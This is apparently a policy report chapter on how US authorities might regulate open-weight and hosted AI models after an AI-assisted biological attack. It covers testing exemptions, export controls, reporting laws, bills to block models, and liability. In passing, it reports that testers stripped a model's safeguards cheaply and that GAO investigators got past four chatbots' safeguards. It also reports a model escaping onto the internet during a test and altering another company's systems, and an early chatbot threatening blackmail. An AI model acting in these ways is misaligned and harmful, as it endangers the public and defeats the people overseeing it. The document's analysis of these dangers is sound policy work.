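After an attack, the US government could try to stop or delay the next dangerous open-weight model, but it could do very little about models that people had already downloaded. It currently does little to regulate open-weight models. The testing framework that the White House finished in August 2026 exempts them, so officials who wanted restrictions would first have to reverse that recent decision.

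### The exemption

People briefed on the framework said the government would test only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, according to the Wall Street Journal report *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026). The chipmaker Nvidia, which also publishes models, can release a new open-weight model without government review.

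*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) describes an administration that wants to control security risks without burdening the industry so heavily that it loses to China. It adds that open models are not yet as capable as the best closed ones. *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the new Little Tech Association. The campaign defended open models in general after some officials had suggested restricting Chinese ones. Nvidia had a commercial interest because businesses that run their own models need chips.

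MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea but sees no reason to exempt them from testing. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, got onto the internet during a test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, and that business decision alone would exempt the model from review. The exemption is also odd because developers of open-weight models can act on test results only before release.

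No one has reported a change to the exemption since August. Officials may have kept the option to review exempt models later if their abilities increase sharply, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese summary of the American reports. Outsiders can't check this because the government is still withholding the framework.

Congress has been moving towards encouraging American open models. A bill reported in September would promote them and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026).

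### Who makes the strongest open-weight models

Chinese companies, including Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, make most of the best open-weight models. Two House committees investigated American companies' use of these models and published a joint report on 20 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the best American open-weight model came tenth in the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese ones. Chinese models made up 41% of the previous year's downloads from the leading repository.

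Several organisations, including the US government's testing centre, CAISI, the research group Epoch AI and Britain's AI Security Institute, have estimated how far open models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI keeps an index of general ability and a separate one for hacking, which appears in its *Open-weight models*. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports the AI Security Institute's result.

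| Source | Models | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models since January | General | 4 months on average |
| AI Security Institute, via Semafor, August 2026 | Best open models | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

None of these figures measures ability in biology, but if biology follows the same pattern, open-weight models would have matched OpenAI's o3 on SecureBio's virology test by about the end of 2025. Officials can use the gap between closed and open-weight models to estimate roughly how long they would have after the first sign of a dangerous ability in a closed model before it appears in an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw.

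### Why export controls stop at publication

Officials used export controls against Anthropic in June and would probably consider them again. But American export rules generally don't apply to material that is already published, meaning that the public can get it and share it without restriction. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* connects this exception to the First Amendment's protection of free speech and access to information. The exception also makes practical sense, because a licence can't keep foreigners from getting something that anyone can download.

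Giving someone access to unpublished weights probably counts as releasing the technology, according to the Harvard Law Review essay. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*. The rule did not cover published weights, however powerful the model. The Trump administration rescinded it that May.

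The Commerce Department could probably impose a similar control on a single company by letter, as it did in June. The company could then try to escape the control by publishing its model. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, criticized the 2025 rule for giving developers this reason to open their models. The department could try to prevent this by changing its regulations so that models with dangerous biological abilities stay under control even after somebody posts them online, as it did in 2020 for files that let a 3D printer make a gun. Such a provision is the closest officials could come to banning publication without Congress, and developers would certainly challenge it in court.

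Export controls are aimed at foreigners, so even a successful one would not stop an American like Bruce Ivins from downloading an American model at home. An article in Just Security makes the same objection and adds that developers would have to check every user's identity, which would end open access.

Khawam (2026) concludes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The most obvious one is the supply of chips for training new models. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reported that in November the Commerce Department restricted sales of AI chips to outside data centres in countries under American arms embargoes and required licences for five more countries. These restrictions could slow the development of the next Chinese model, but they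 don't affect existing ones.

### Testing before publication

Ending the exemption would be the quickest step. The White House could tell developers of open-weight models that it now expected to see their models too. No statute would require them to agree, but after an attack few American companies would want to be the first to refuse.

Testers would have to examine the model without its safeguards, because that is the version an attacker would use. The House committees cite an assessment of Z.ai's newest model in which testers cut its refusal rate for dangerous requests from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%, at an estimated cost of $4,400. MacCarthy describes how a researcher at the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese model with its safeguards removed for help with starting a pandemic and got an answer, though this doesn't show that the answer would have worked.

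Testing an open model may show that it is too dangerous to publish at all, given that users can remove its safeguards. The government would then need a way to prevent publication, which a voluntary scheme does not provide. The tests would need to cover biology as well as hacking. MacCarthy gives a weaker argument against people who think requiring safeguards on open models is pointless, which is that users can also remove safety features from closed models, for instance by fine-tuning them (training them further on chosen examples). But the company running a closed model can close the user's account.

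Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel take a middle position in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, arguing that better technical safeguards, new standards and a better-prepared society could make open models safer. After an attack, standards might appeal to a White House that wanted to act without abandoning American open models.

### Removing dangerous biology from the training data

Developers can leave dangerous biology out of a model's training data, so there is less for anyone to unlock later. In 2025, researchers from EleutherAI, a nonprofit, and the UK AI Security Institute tried this with small language models. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the missing knowledge. But they could still use dangerous information that a user gave them, so a model with a search tool might find what its developers had left out. The method also makes a model less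 useful to honest virologists, and it works only for models not yet trained.

Biological design tools are a harder case because their training data is all biological. Evo 2, which the nonprofit Arc Institute, Stanford University and Nvidia announced in February 2025, was trained on more than 128,000 genomes. The developers of the first Evo model kept harmful viral data out of its training, but CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* reports that users could add the data back through fine-tuning. Even so, Evo was one of only a few design tools with any such safeguard.

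Rules written for chatbots tend not to cover biological design tools, which need much less computing power and often come from universities. Biden's AI order, since revoked, addressed this by setting the computing threshold for reporting a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences than for other models. CSIS wants CAISI to test the most advanced design tools, including noncommercial ones. No law requires developers to filter their training data, but the government could make filtering a condition of research grants, as it has done with buying DNA from approved suppliers. That would cover many academic laboratories without a new statute.

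Officials would probably try a measure like this after an attack with a newly designed pathogen. It would make less sense after an attack with natural anthrax or ricin, because a design tool would have been little help to the attacker.

### Copies that nobody can recall

The select-agent system, under which laboratories register dangerous pathogens, would fit open-weight models poorly because it relies on each pathogen stock being a physical thing in a known building. An inspector can look in the freezer, the FBI can check the staff, and a laboratory that no longer wants its samples can destroy them. Anyone can copy a published model perfectly, and deleting one copy does not affect the rest. In this respect the model resembles anthrax found in nature, which laboratory registration does not control. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in its joint report with the House committee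 on China, points out that users can also adapt and rename a downloaded model and build it into other products, which makes it far harder to trace than a piece of equipment.

The government has more influence over the places where people find and run models. MacCarthy argues that an American ban could reach Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Restricting cloud services would help limit use of the largest models, which are too big for an ordinary computer. Beam, which the American start-up Reflection AI released in October, has 501 billion parameters. Even at one byte each, the parameters would take up about 500 gigabytes of memory, so most people would have to rent a machine to run it.

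After an attack, these companies would probably remove a particular model if officials asked. The government would need a statute to impose a lasting duty to check files and customers. Even that would leave gaps, since smaller models run on private machines and people could get the files from foreign sites or from each other. Tony Peng, a reporter quoted by MacCarthy, says that people share published weights around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop only legitimate users. MacCarthy compares this to the argument that gun laws disarm only the law-abiding, and answers that governments ban many things they cannot eliminate.

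The strength of that answer depends on the attacker. A group with a capable programmer needs only one copy and will find it. But many people who plan violence use whatever chatbot is easiest to reach, and some would give up or make mistakes if permissive models were hard to find.

### Restrictions on Chinese models

Measures against Chinese models have the most political support, and several have already been proposed. The House committees recommend barring these models from federal systems, contract work and the riskiest parts of critical infrastructure. On 1 October 2026, representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced the China FIREWALL Act, which would stop federal agencies from using or buying models from "foreign entities of concern". It would also cover software built on such models, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Section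 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would impose a similar ban on the Defense Department, covering Chinese models and those substantially derived from them.

These proposals mainly address spying, security flaws and dependence on China. They would do almost nothing to prevent a biological attack, because restrictions on federal contracts would not stop a terrorist from downloading a model.

A ban on commercial use would go further, but the government's existing powers are poorly suited to one. One option is the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a government panel approved adding DeepSeek, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Z.ai is already on the list, but its models remain freely available because the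 list mainly controls what Americans send to a company, not what they download from it.

The president also has emergency powers over foreign commerce, but the Berman Amendment stops presidents from using them against "informational materials". An AI model may count as such material, according to the Harvard Law Review essay. In 2020 federal judges relied on this limit when they blocked Trump's attempt to ban the Chinese-owned app TikTok. Congress later passed a law that required TikTok's owner to sell the app or withdraw it from the American market, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025.

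A statute against Chinese AI models would therefore be more likely to survive a court challenge than a presidential order, though the reasoning in the TikTok ruling might not apply to it. The court relied on the danger that China would collect Americans' data, and a model running on an American company's own servers need not send any data to China.

A commercial ban would also be expensive for American businesses. The delivery company DoorDash told the House committees that it had made significant use of 25 families of Chinese models, and that replacing one inside a larger system could take up to six months. The committees compare the situation to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress set aside $5 billion to remove.

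### A ban on publishing weights

Congress could go further and ban publishing the weights of models above some level of danger. Such a law would stop American developers directly, but the courts might strike it down. Judges are especially reluctant to let the government block publication in advance. In the 1990s programmers challenged export rules that kept them from posting encryption software, and two federal appeals courts found that source code, the instructions programmers write and read, is protected speech. One of them later withdrew its opinion. The government relaxed the rules in 2000, and the Supreme Court never settled the question.

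It is unclear whether those rulings extend to weights. The judges stressed that programmers use source code to communicate. Nobody can read a list of 500 billion numbers, so the government could argue that a model is closer to a machine than to a message. Developers could answer that scientists share and study weights in their research, and that models mostly produce text. Even if weights are speech, a court might accept a narrow law based on what a model can do. A ban based on tested biological ability would have a better chance than one covering every large model.

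A deadly attack would make judges more willing to accept limits on releasing model weights, but those limits might not matter for long. In 1979 a federal judge stopped The Progressive, a magazine, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper had published similar information. A ban on releasing American weights would be similarly ineffective if a Chinese company released the weights of an equally capable model.

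### Restriction or openness?

Supporters of restriction can point out that misjudging a hosted model may endanger people for weeks, while the danger from a misjudged open model may last as long as anyone keeps a copy. Even a year's delay could be valuable because it would give the government time to put DNA screening in place and vaccine developers time to prepare.

An American rule could also influence other countries. MacCarthy wants foreign and domestic models alike to meet American safety requirements before they enter the American market, which would give Chinese companies a reason to cooperate. China might also cooperate for its own protection, since its cities are as exposed to a contagious virus as American ones. According to the House committees, the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, so Chinese developers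 may not keep publishing all their models.

Defenders of open-weight models argue that many people besides attackers need them. Researchers can study an open model's inner workings. A hospital can run one without sending patients' records to another company, and a government letter can't suddenly cut off its access, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* argues that a mix of open and closed models also spreads defensive tools more widely.

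The same essay disputes the view of Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, that open models discourage investment in better ones. It argues that customers preferring a free model to an expensive one is ordinary competition. Both OpenAI and Nvidia have a financial interest in the question, because OpenAI sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells the chips that open ones need.

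Foreign competition is the most serious objection to a ban. The day after the June order against Anthropic, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to use and advertised its "borderless access", according to an article in Lawfare. Z.ai must have prepared the release earlier, but the order made its advertising more persuasive. The best American open model currently ranks below six Chinese ones, so attackers would still have better models to use if American ones were banned. Honest users would also have fewer models they could trust.

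These arguments are much stronger against a general ban than against testing. A review of the few most capable models before publication would delay researchers by perhaps a month and leave nearly all existing open models alone. Such a review would also matter more if Congress achieved its current aim of building American open models as good as China's, because the next dangerous release might then be American.

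### Which model did the attacker use?

An attack that used an American open-weight model would put the most pressure on the exemption. Officials would have to explain why nobody had tested the model, and Congress would have an American company it could summon and regulate. The company could argue that the attacker had altered its model and that a Chinese model would have worked just as well. Those arguments might protect it from a lawsuit, but the exemption would probably still end.

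If the model were Chinese, the bills already in Congress would move quickly, although they have little to do with biology. Members of both parties could vote for them without restricting an American developer, and the administration would find it harder to spare DeepSeek for the sake of relations with Beijing. Some people would also call for punishing China. Officials should treat those calls cautiously, because publishing a model that a terrorist later uses is very different from helping the terrorist. The early suspicion of Iraq after the anthrax letters shows how easily the two could be confused. The administration might get more by asking Beijing to hold back the next Chinese models, since only Beijing can stop a Chinese company from publishing them.

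If the attacker used a hosted model, attention would turn to the company that ran it, and open-weight models might escape new rules at first. But stricter limits on hosted models would send some users to open ones, much as the reseller in Anthropic's chikungunya case turned to more permissive models. Companies facing new rules would quickly point this out and demand that the rules apply to their open-weight competitors too.

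If investigators never learned which model the attacker had used, each side in the policy debate could blame the kind of model it already wanted to restrict.

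## What would be demanded of companies that run AI models?

If investigators traced an attack to a hosted model, Congress and the press would ask what the company had known about the attacker. Officials would probably press AI companies to verify users' identities before giving them advanced help with biology, keep better records, report suspicious users to the authorities, submit models to outside testing before release, and compensate victims. Companies already do some of this by choice, but American law requires little of it. Several detailed bills were still pending in Congress in early December 2026.

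### Checking who is asking

AI companies mostly decide what to answer by looking at the question. NTI's *Risky Business* describes how OpenAI sorts biological requests into three categories. OpenAI's models refuse direct requests for help with weapons (red) and answer questions about basic science (green). Requests that could come from either a scientist or an attacker (yellow) usually get only a general answer.

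General answers are of little use to a working virologist, so companies have started to give vetted customers more help. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 describes a programme that offers a less restricted model to trusted life science institutions. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), biomedical research organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2, while the public gets Fable 5.2, which has strong biology safeguards.

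The state laws on frontier AI don't cover who may use a model. SecureBio, which wants a national rule on verified access, complains that companies largely decide this on their own, with results ranging from broad restrictions on some groups of users to open release. After an attack, companies could probably comply with such a rule within days, because they already have stricter and looser versions of their models and could move more questions behind the identity check.

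The check would be easy for a professor at a large university, since her employer can vouch for her. It would be harder for students, biologists between jobs, tiny start-ups and scientists in countries where the company knows no institutions. It would also create a list linking real names to questions about pathogens, and thieves and foreign intelligence services would want that list. The check would have to cover resellers too, since some of the users in Anthropic's five cases used them to hide their identities.

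### Records and reports to the police

Under the new federal policy on synthetic DNA, approved suppliers must keep order records for at least eight years. AI companies have no comparable duty and largely set their own retention periods. While investigators seek a warrant, federal law lets them order communications and cloud providers to preserve an account's records for 90 days, renewable once, but such an order doesn't help if the company never kept the conversation.

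The law also allows, but does not require, a provider to disclose a customer's messages in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. In February 2026 an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI then disclosed that it had closed the attacker's account the previous June over violent content. It had considered telling the Canadian police, but decided that the case did not meet its threshold for doing so. If a similar decision came to light after a biological attack, companies would find it very hard to resist a legal duty to report.

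Congress has imposed reporting duties on other industries. Online services must report child sexual abuse material they find, and banks must report transactions they suspect involve crime. The Treasury's financial crime unit received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2023, far more than investigators could follow up individually.

Screening for biological attackers would have the same problem, because they are so rare. Suppose ten million people ask a company's models about biology and ten of them are planning an attack. Software that caught all ten, and wrongly flagged only one in a thousand of the others, would flag about 10,010 people. If the company reported them all to the FBI, about 999 of every 1,000 would be innocent, and many would be biologists.

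Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want Congress to require companies to monitor their models for misuse after release and to report incidents. Compulsory monitoring raises a constitutional problem because the Fourth Amendment restricts government searches, and a court might treat a company that reads its users' conversations on government orders as the government's agent. The court could then exclude the evidence. The law on child abuse material avoids some of this difficulty by requiring services to report the material they find but not to search for it.

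Companies often notice signs of misuse. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November, reports that all four produced feasible information for an attack, each in under 12 hours. Two plans involved explosives and two the electricity grid. Safeguards reacted in every case, for instance by refusing or suspending an account, but the investigators got past them. The information was not new, though GAO found that the models assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months.

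GAO did not test biology, where OpenAI says its safeguards are most comprehensive, so the result doesn't show that the same models would help with a pathogen. But it does suggest that Congress could sensibly limit a reporting law, at first, to accounts that a company has already suspended over dangerous biology. This would produce far fewer names than reporting every flagged conversation.

### Would a foiled plot have to be reported?

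Three states have passed laws on frontier AI that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, compares the laws.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

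New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

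A developer would probably not have to report a foiled biological plot under any of these laws. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, a theft of model weights or a loss of control that leads to death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows greatly increased risk. A chatbot helping a plotter whom the police arrest in time fits none of these. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes the same requirement of actual harm when it compares the California and New York laws with a federal draft, and Illinois's law is similar. The 24-hour rule wouldn't apply either, because it covers only critical safety incidents.

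Even a successful attack might not meet California's definition of a catastrophic risk, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An attack on the scale of the anthrax letters, which made 22 people ill, would fall below that threshold. A prosecutor could argue that those cases were part of a larger risk the model had created, but the company's lawyers could credibly reply that there were too few casualties. In practice, a company would probably report a deadly attack anyway, since concealing it would be ruinous. A legal duty to report would make the most difference after a foiled plot, which the company could easily keep quiet about.

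The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July, comes closer to covering foiled plots. It uses a similar definition of a critical safety incident, but would also require large developers to report catastrophic risks that arise from their models. A plot in which a model had given serious help towards a mass killing would probably qualify. One in which the plotter had looked up facts available elsewhere would not, because the bill excludes such information. Another House bill, from June, would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

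Reports under the FRONTIER Act would go to a new Commerce Department official and concern models, not customers, so a company could fully obey the law without ever telling the FBI about a suspicious user. California's choices could influence how other governments handle such gaps. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi (2026) expects the way the state carries out its law to affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad.

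### Testing before release

The largest companies already invite some outside scrutiny. OpenAI has offered up to $50,000 to anyone who finds a universal way around ChatGPT's biological safeguards, according to the Congressional Research Service. Some developers give independent testers access to their models before release. SecureBio, which does such testing, says that access varies between developers, that companies often decide what the testers may examine, and that nothing obliges a company to act on the results.

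On 6 October 2026 President Trump and the leaders of several large AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Superintelligence, which calls for internal monitoring, independent assessments and board oversight. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A first round of audits could therefore begin in 2027 without a new law.

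Under the July FRONTIER Act, a large developer would hire an auditor each year to check that it had followed its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily. Only the largest developers would also need a licensed "independent verification organisation" to assess whether their precautions were good enough. After an attack, people would want to know whether anyone had tested how much the model could help an attacker, and a compliance audit might not have covered that.

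NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, objects that audits and data-sharing could expose trade secrets and private records, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The risk is real, since an auditor with access to several companies would attract spies. But the companies already share models with government testers, and Congress could require the same security from private auditors. Virginia's legislature has ordered a study of a gentler approach, in which companies would volunteer for checks and earn a seal of approval.

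### Who could block a model

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, among its sponsors. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published draft text for the SAFE AI Act on 2 December. Maloy is a Republican, so the SAFE AI Act is now the only one of the three bills with support from both parties.

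Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which Politico published in October. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that only the Commerce Department could stop a model, and that the bill's threshold is 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the government would have to convince a court before stopping a model.

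| Proposal | Who could block a model | What would justify it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Commerce secretary | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, or a preliminary one for a short order | In a House committee, with a revised version since published |
| MONITOR Act | A new Commerce Department regulator | The developer's failure to win approval, which it would need before release | Just introduced in the Senate |
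| SAFE AI Act | Commerce secretary | Unacceptable danger or, for an emergency order, "serious and immediate danger" | Discussion draft |
| Anthropic's draft | Commerce Department, through a court | Proof to the court of an imminent catastrophic risk | Not introduced, with some wording under revision |

The proposals differ most in who bears the burden of proof. The MONITOR Act would require a developer to satisfy the government before releasing a model, while Anthropic's bill would require the government to satisfy a judge before stopping one. Anthropic has an obvious interest in judicial review because it lost two models because of a letter in June, but review is also a reasonable protection against officials who act on a misunderstanding. It would also delay action when officials know least and have the greatest reason to hurry.

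The July FRONTIER Act falls between the two. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend a model immediately on a preliminary judgement, without notice if the danger was too urgent to wait. That order would lapse after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

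An attack that killed five people could still justify such an order, because the test is the risk of future harm. Officials would have to find that the model could help someone kill or seriously injure more than 50 people by providing assistance that was not publicly available. They might have only a day to decide whether the model provides this kind of assistance, known as uplift.

The July bill would also bar federal officials from restricting a model over imminent catastrophic risk in any other way. This might not prevent another order like the June one against Anthropic. That order was based on the danger that foreign military intelligence would get the models, and a commerce secretary could give the same reason again.

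The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, describes the bill as "a floor – not a ceiling", meaning states could pass stricter laws. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden the main duties in the three state laws, but none of the three bills would now override stronger state requirements. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills but criticise its timetable. The secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, while most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

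In September, Senate majority leader John Thune was negotiating another bill with Republican Ted Cruz of Texas and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. Cruz said the talks concerned catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the AI Kill Switch Act would give Homeland Security a similar emergency power.

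Congress has not moved quickly on any of these proposals. Eleven AI bills got through committee in the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). An attack would make Congress move faster. The emergency power would probably pass first, since almost every proposal contains one and it costs companies nothing until someone uses it. Members would find it much harder to agree on licensing.

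### Who would pay the victims

No federal law settles who pays when an attacker has used a chatbot, so victims would have to sue under ordinary state law on negligence or defective products. They would need to persuade a court that the company caused their injuries, even though a criminal chose to inflict them. The case would probably fail if the attacker had used the chatbot only to look up incidental details, and would be much stronger if the model had supplied expertise the attacker lacked. The victims' lawyers would need the transcript to prove that it had.

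Lawsuits over biological attacks are slow. The widow of Robert Stevens, the first person to die from the anthrax letters, sued the federal government in 2003 over security at its laboratory. The government settled for $2.5 million in 2011 without admitting fault.

The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This rule would suit a case in which a model broke into a company's computers by itself, but it suits a biological attack less well, because a person, rather than the model, releases the pathogen. The Senate negotiators want a duty of care that would require companies to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. That might help victims more, because a court could decide whether a company's safeguards had met that standard, if the final law allowed victims to sue over it.

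In a short appendix on liability for biological risks from AI models, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues mainly recommend combining binding safety rules with rewards. These include a "safe harbour" that would protect companies from some claims if they accepted independent audits and rigorous attempts to break their safeguards. SecureBio supports a similar arrangement, arguing that it would give developers a reason to look for problems early. Without one, a company might prefer not to test, since a bad result could become evidence against it.

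If a company could earn safe harbour protection by passing an easy audit, victims would lose their claims without any gain in safety. Even a well-drafted liability law would not make companies as careful as the danger warrants, because a serious epidemic could do more damage than any AI company could pay for. Small companies could pay for very little of it.

### Smaller companies

The bills largely exempt small developers. The July FRONTIER Act would apply only to companies that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would require safety frameworks and annual audits only from those that had also spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and earned more than $50 million. The strictest tier would start at $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue.

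These thresholds protect competition but leave a gap. A company that hosts somebody else's open-weight model and rents out access to it would generally fall outside the bill, as it does outside California's law, because it did not train the model. Yet it could keep records and close accounts. An attacker whom the large companies had turned away might well try such a company next.

After an attack through a small AI service, Congress would probably extend some duties to such services. A start-up with ten employees could not keep biologists on call to review suspicious conversations, and a strict rule might drive its customers to the large companies. Under the new DNA policy, DNA suppliers can use a screener that the government has verified. Small AI services could meet their duties in a similar way, by buying identity checks and biological screening from a specialist, if the government certified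 some.

### Triggers agreed before a crisis

Raj Panjabi, a former White House biosecurity official, wants the government to decide before an emergency what evidence would make it act. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (2026), he recalls a night in 2023 when bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president immediately. Panjabi told him to wait, because officials had already agreed that the trigger would be sustained spread between people, and hospital data showed no unusual number of cases.

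He proposes three triggers for AI and biology:

| Trigger | Action |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced training uses AI to solve laboratory problems that used to need an expert's judgement | Independent testing of models before release |
| Someone orders a dangerous AI-generated sequence, or runs it through an automated laboratory | Ways to mark and trace the output of biological design tools |
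| Proof that AI has greatly reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work | Wider screening by DNA suppliers, automated laboratories and makers of benchtop machines |

Panjabi's idea of tying actions to triggers would help with the problem that the June order exposed, when officials improvised a response to a single weakness. It could also restrain officials, since he deliberately leaves a chatbot answering an alarming question off his list of triggers. But the actions are mostly precautions that would take months to set up, and they would be more useful before a trigger than after it. An emergency plan would also need to specify who acts within the first day and what they do about the model the attacker used.

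SecureBio points out that someone must also have the authority to declare that a threshold has been crossed. Officials could watch for sustained spread of bird flu in hospital data that governments already collected. But the best evidence for Panjabi's first trigger would be in an AI company's private logs, and at present the government would see it only if the company chose to share it or investigators already knew whose records to request.

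## Would the response deal with misuse and neglect misalignment?

The response would probably deal with misuse and neglect misalignment at first. Identity checks, reports on suspicious customers and DNA screening aim to keep dangerous people from getting help. They would do little about an AI system that caused harm without anyone asking it to. Outside testing and emergency shutdown powers could address both dangers, but only if Congress wrote them to cover how a system behaves as well as who uses it.

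If a terrorist killed people with help from a chatbot, the obvious lesson would seem to be that the wrong person had a powerful tool. Legislators who drew that lesson would write rules about who may use AI and for what. The worry is that they would have no particular reason to ask how developers train their models, what the models do when a task gets difficult, or whether anyone could stop one that misbehaved.

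This worry combines a forecast that the response will concentrate on users with a belief that the systems themselves are the larger danger. Someone who thinks misalignment is a minor problem could accept the forecast without being worried by it.

The evidence on the second claim is unsettled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, warns that a misaligned system might give false information, hide what it had done or resist being shut down. An early version of one leading chatbot told a user that it could blackmail and expose them, which nobody had intended. The experts are unsure whether such episodes foreshadow anything worse, and whether current research on misalignment will be enough as systems become more capable.

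### The lesson companies might draw

The best-known warning about misalignment comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of the most advanced AI. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would probably kill everyone if companies built it with current methods.

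*Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book, describes a hypothetical terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies might use the attack to argue for faster AI development. They might say that the real danger had always been AI in the wrong hands, and that governments must let them hurry to build better AI for pandemic defence. If the terrorist had used a jailbreak, the companies might say that the model had been too stupid to notice the trick and that a more intelligent one would be safer.

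Yudkowsky and Soares admit that this may be too cynical. But the companies' arguments would persuade people partly because they would be partly true. AI probably would help scientists develop a vaccine, and developers can make jailbreaks harder, as Anthropic did within weeks of the June order. Neither would make it safe to build a much more powerful system.

They also have a deeper reason for expecting officials to learn the wrong lesson. They think a misaligned superintelligence would not make a clumsy mistake that gave people time to recover, so any disaster that people survive must come from a weaker system. Officials could then treat the disaster as a problem with weak systems. This argument depends on how suddenly dangerous AI arrives. If abilities grow unevenly, misaligned systems may fail visibly while they are still easy to stop. The break-in at Hugging Face in July was arguably such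 a failure.

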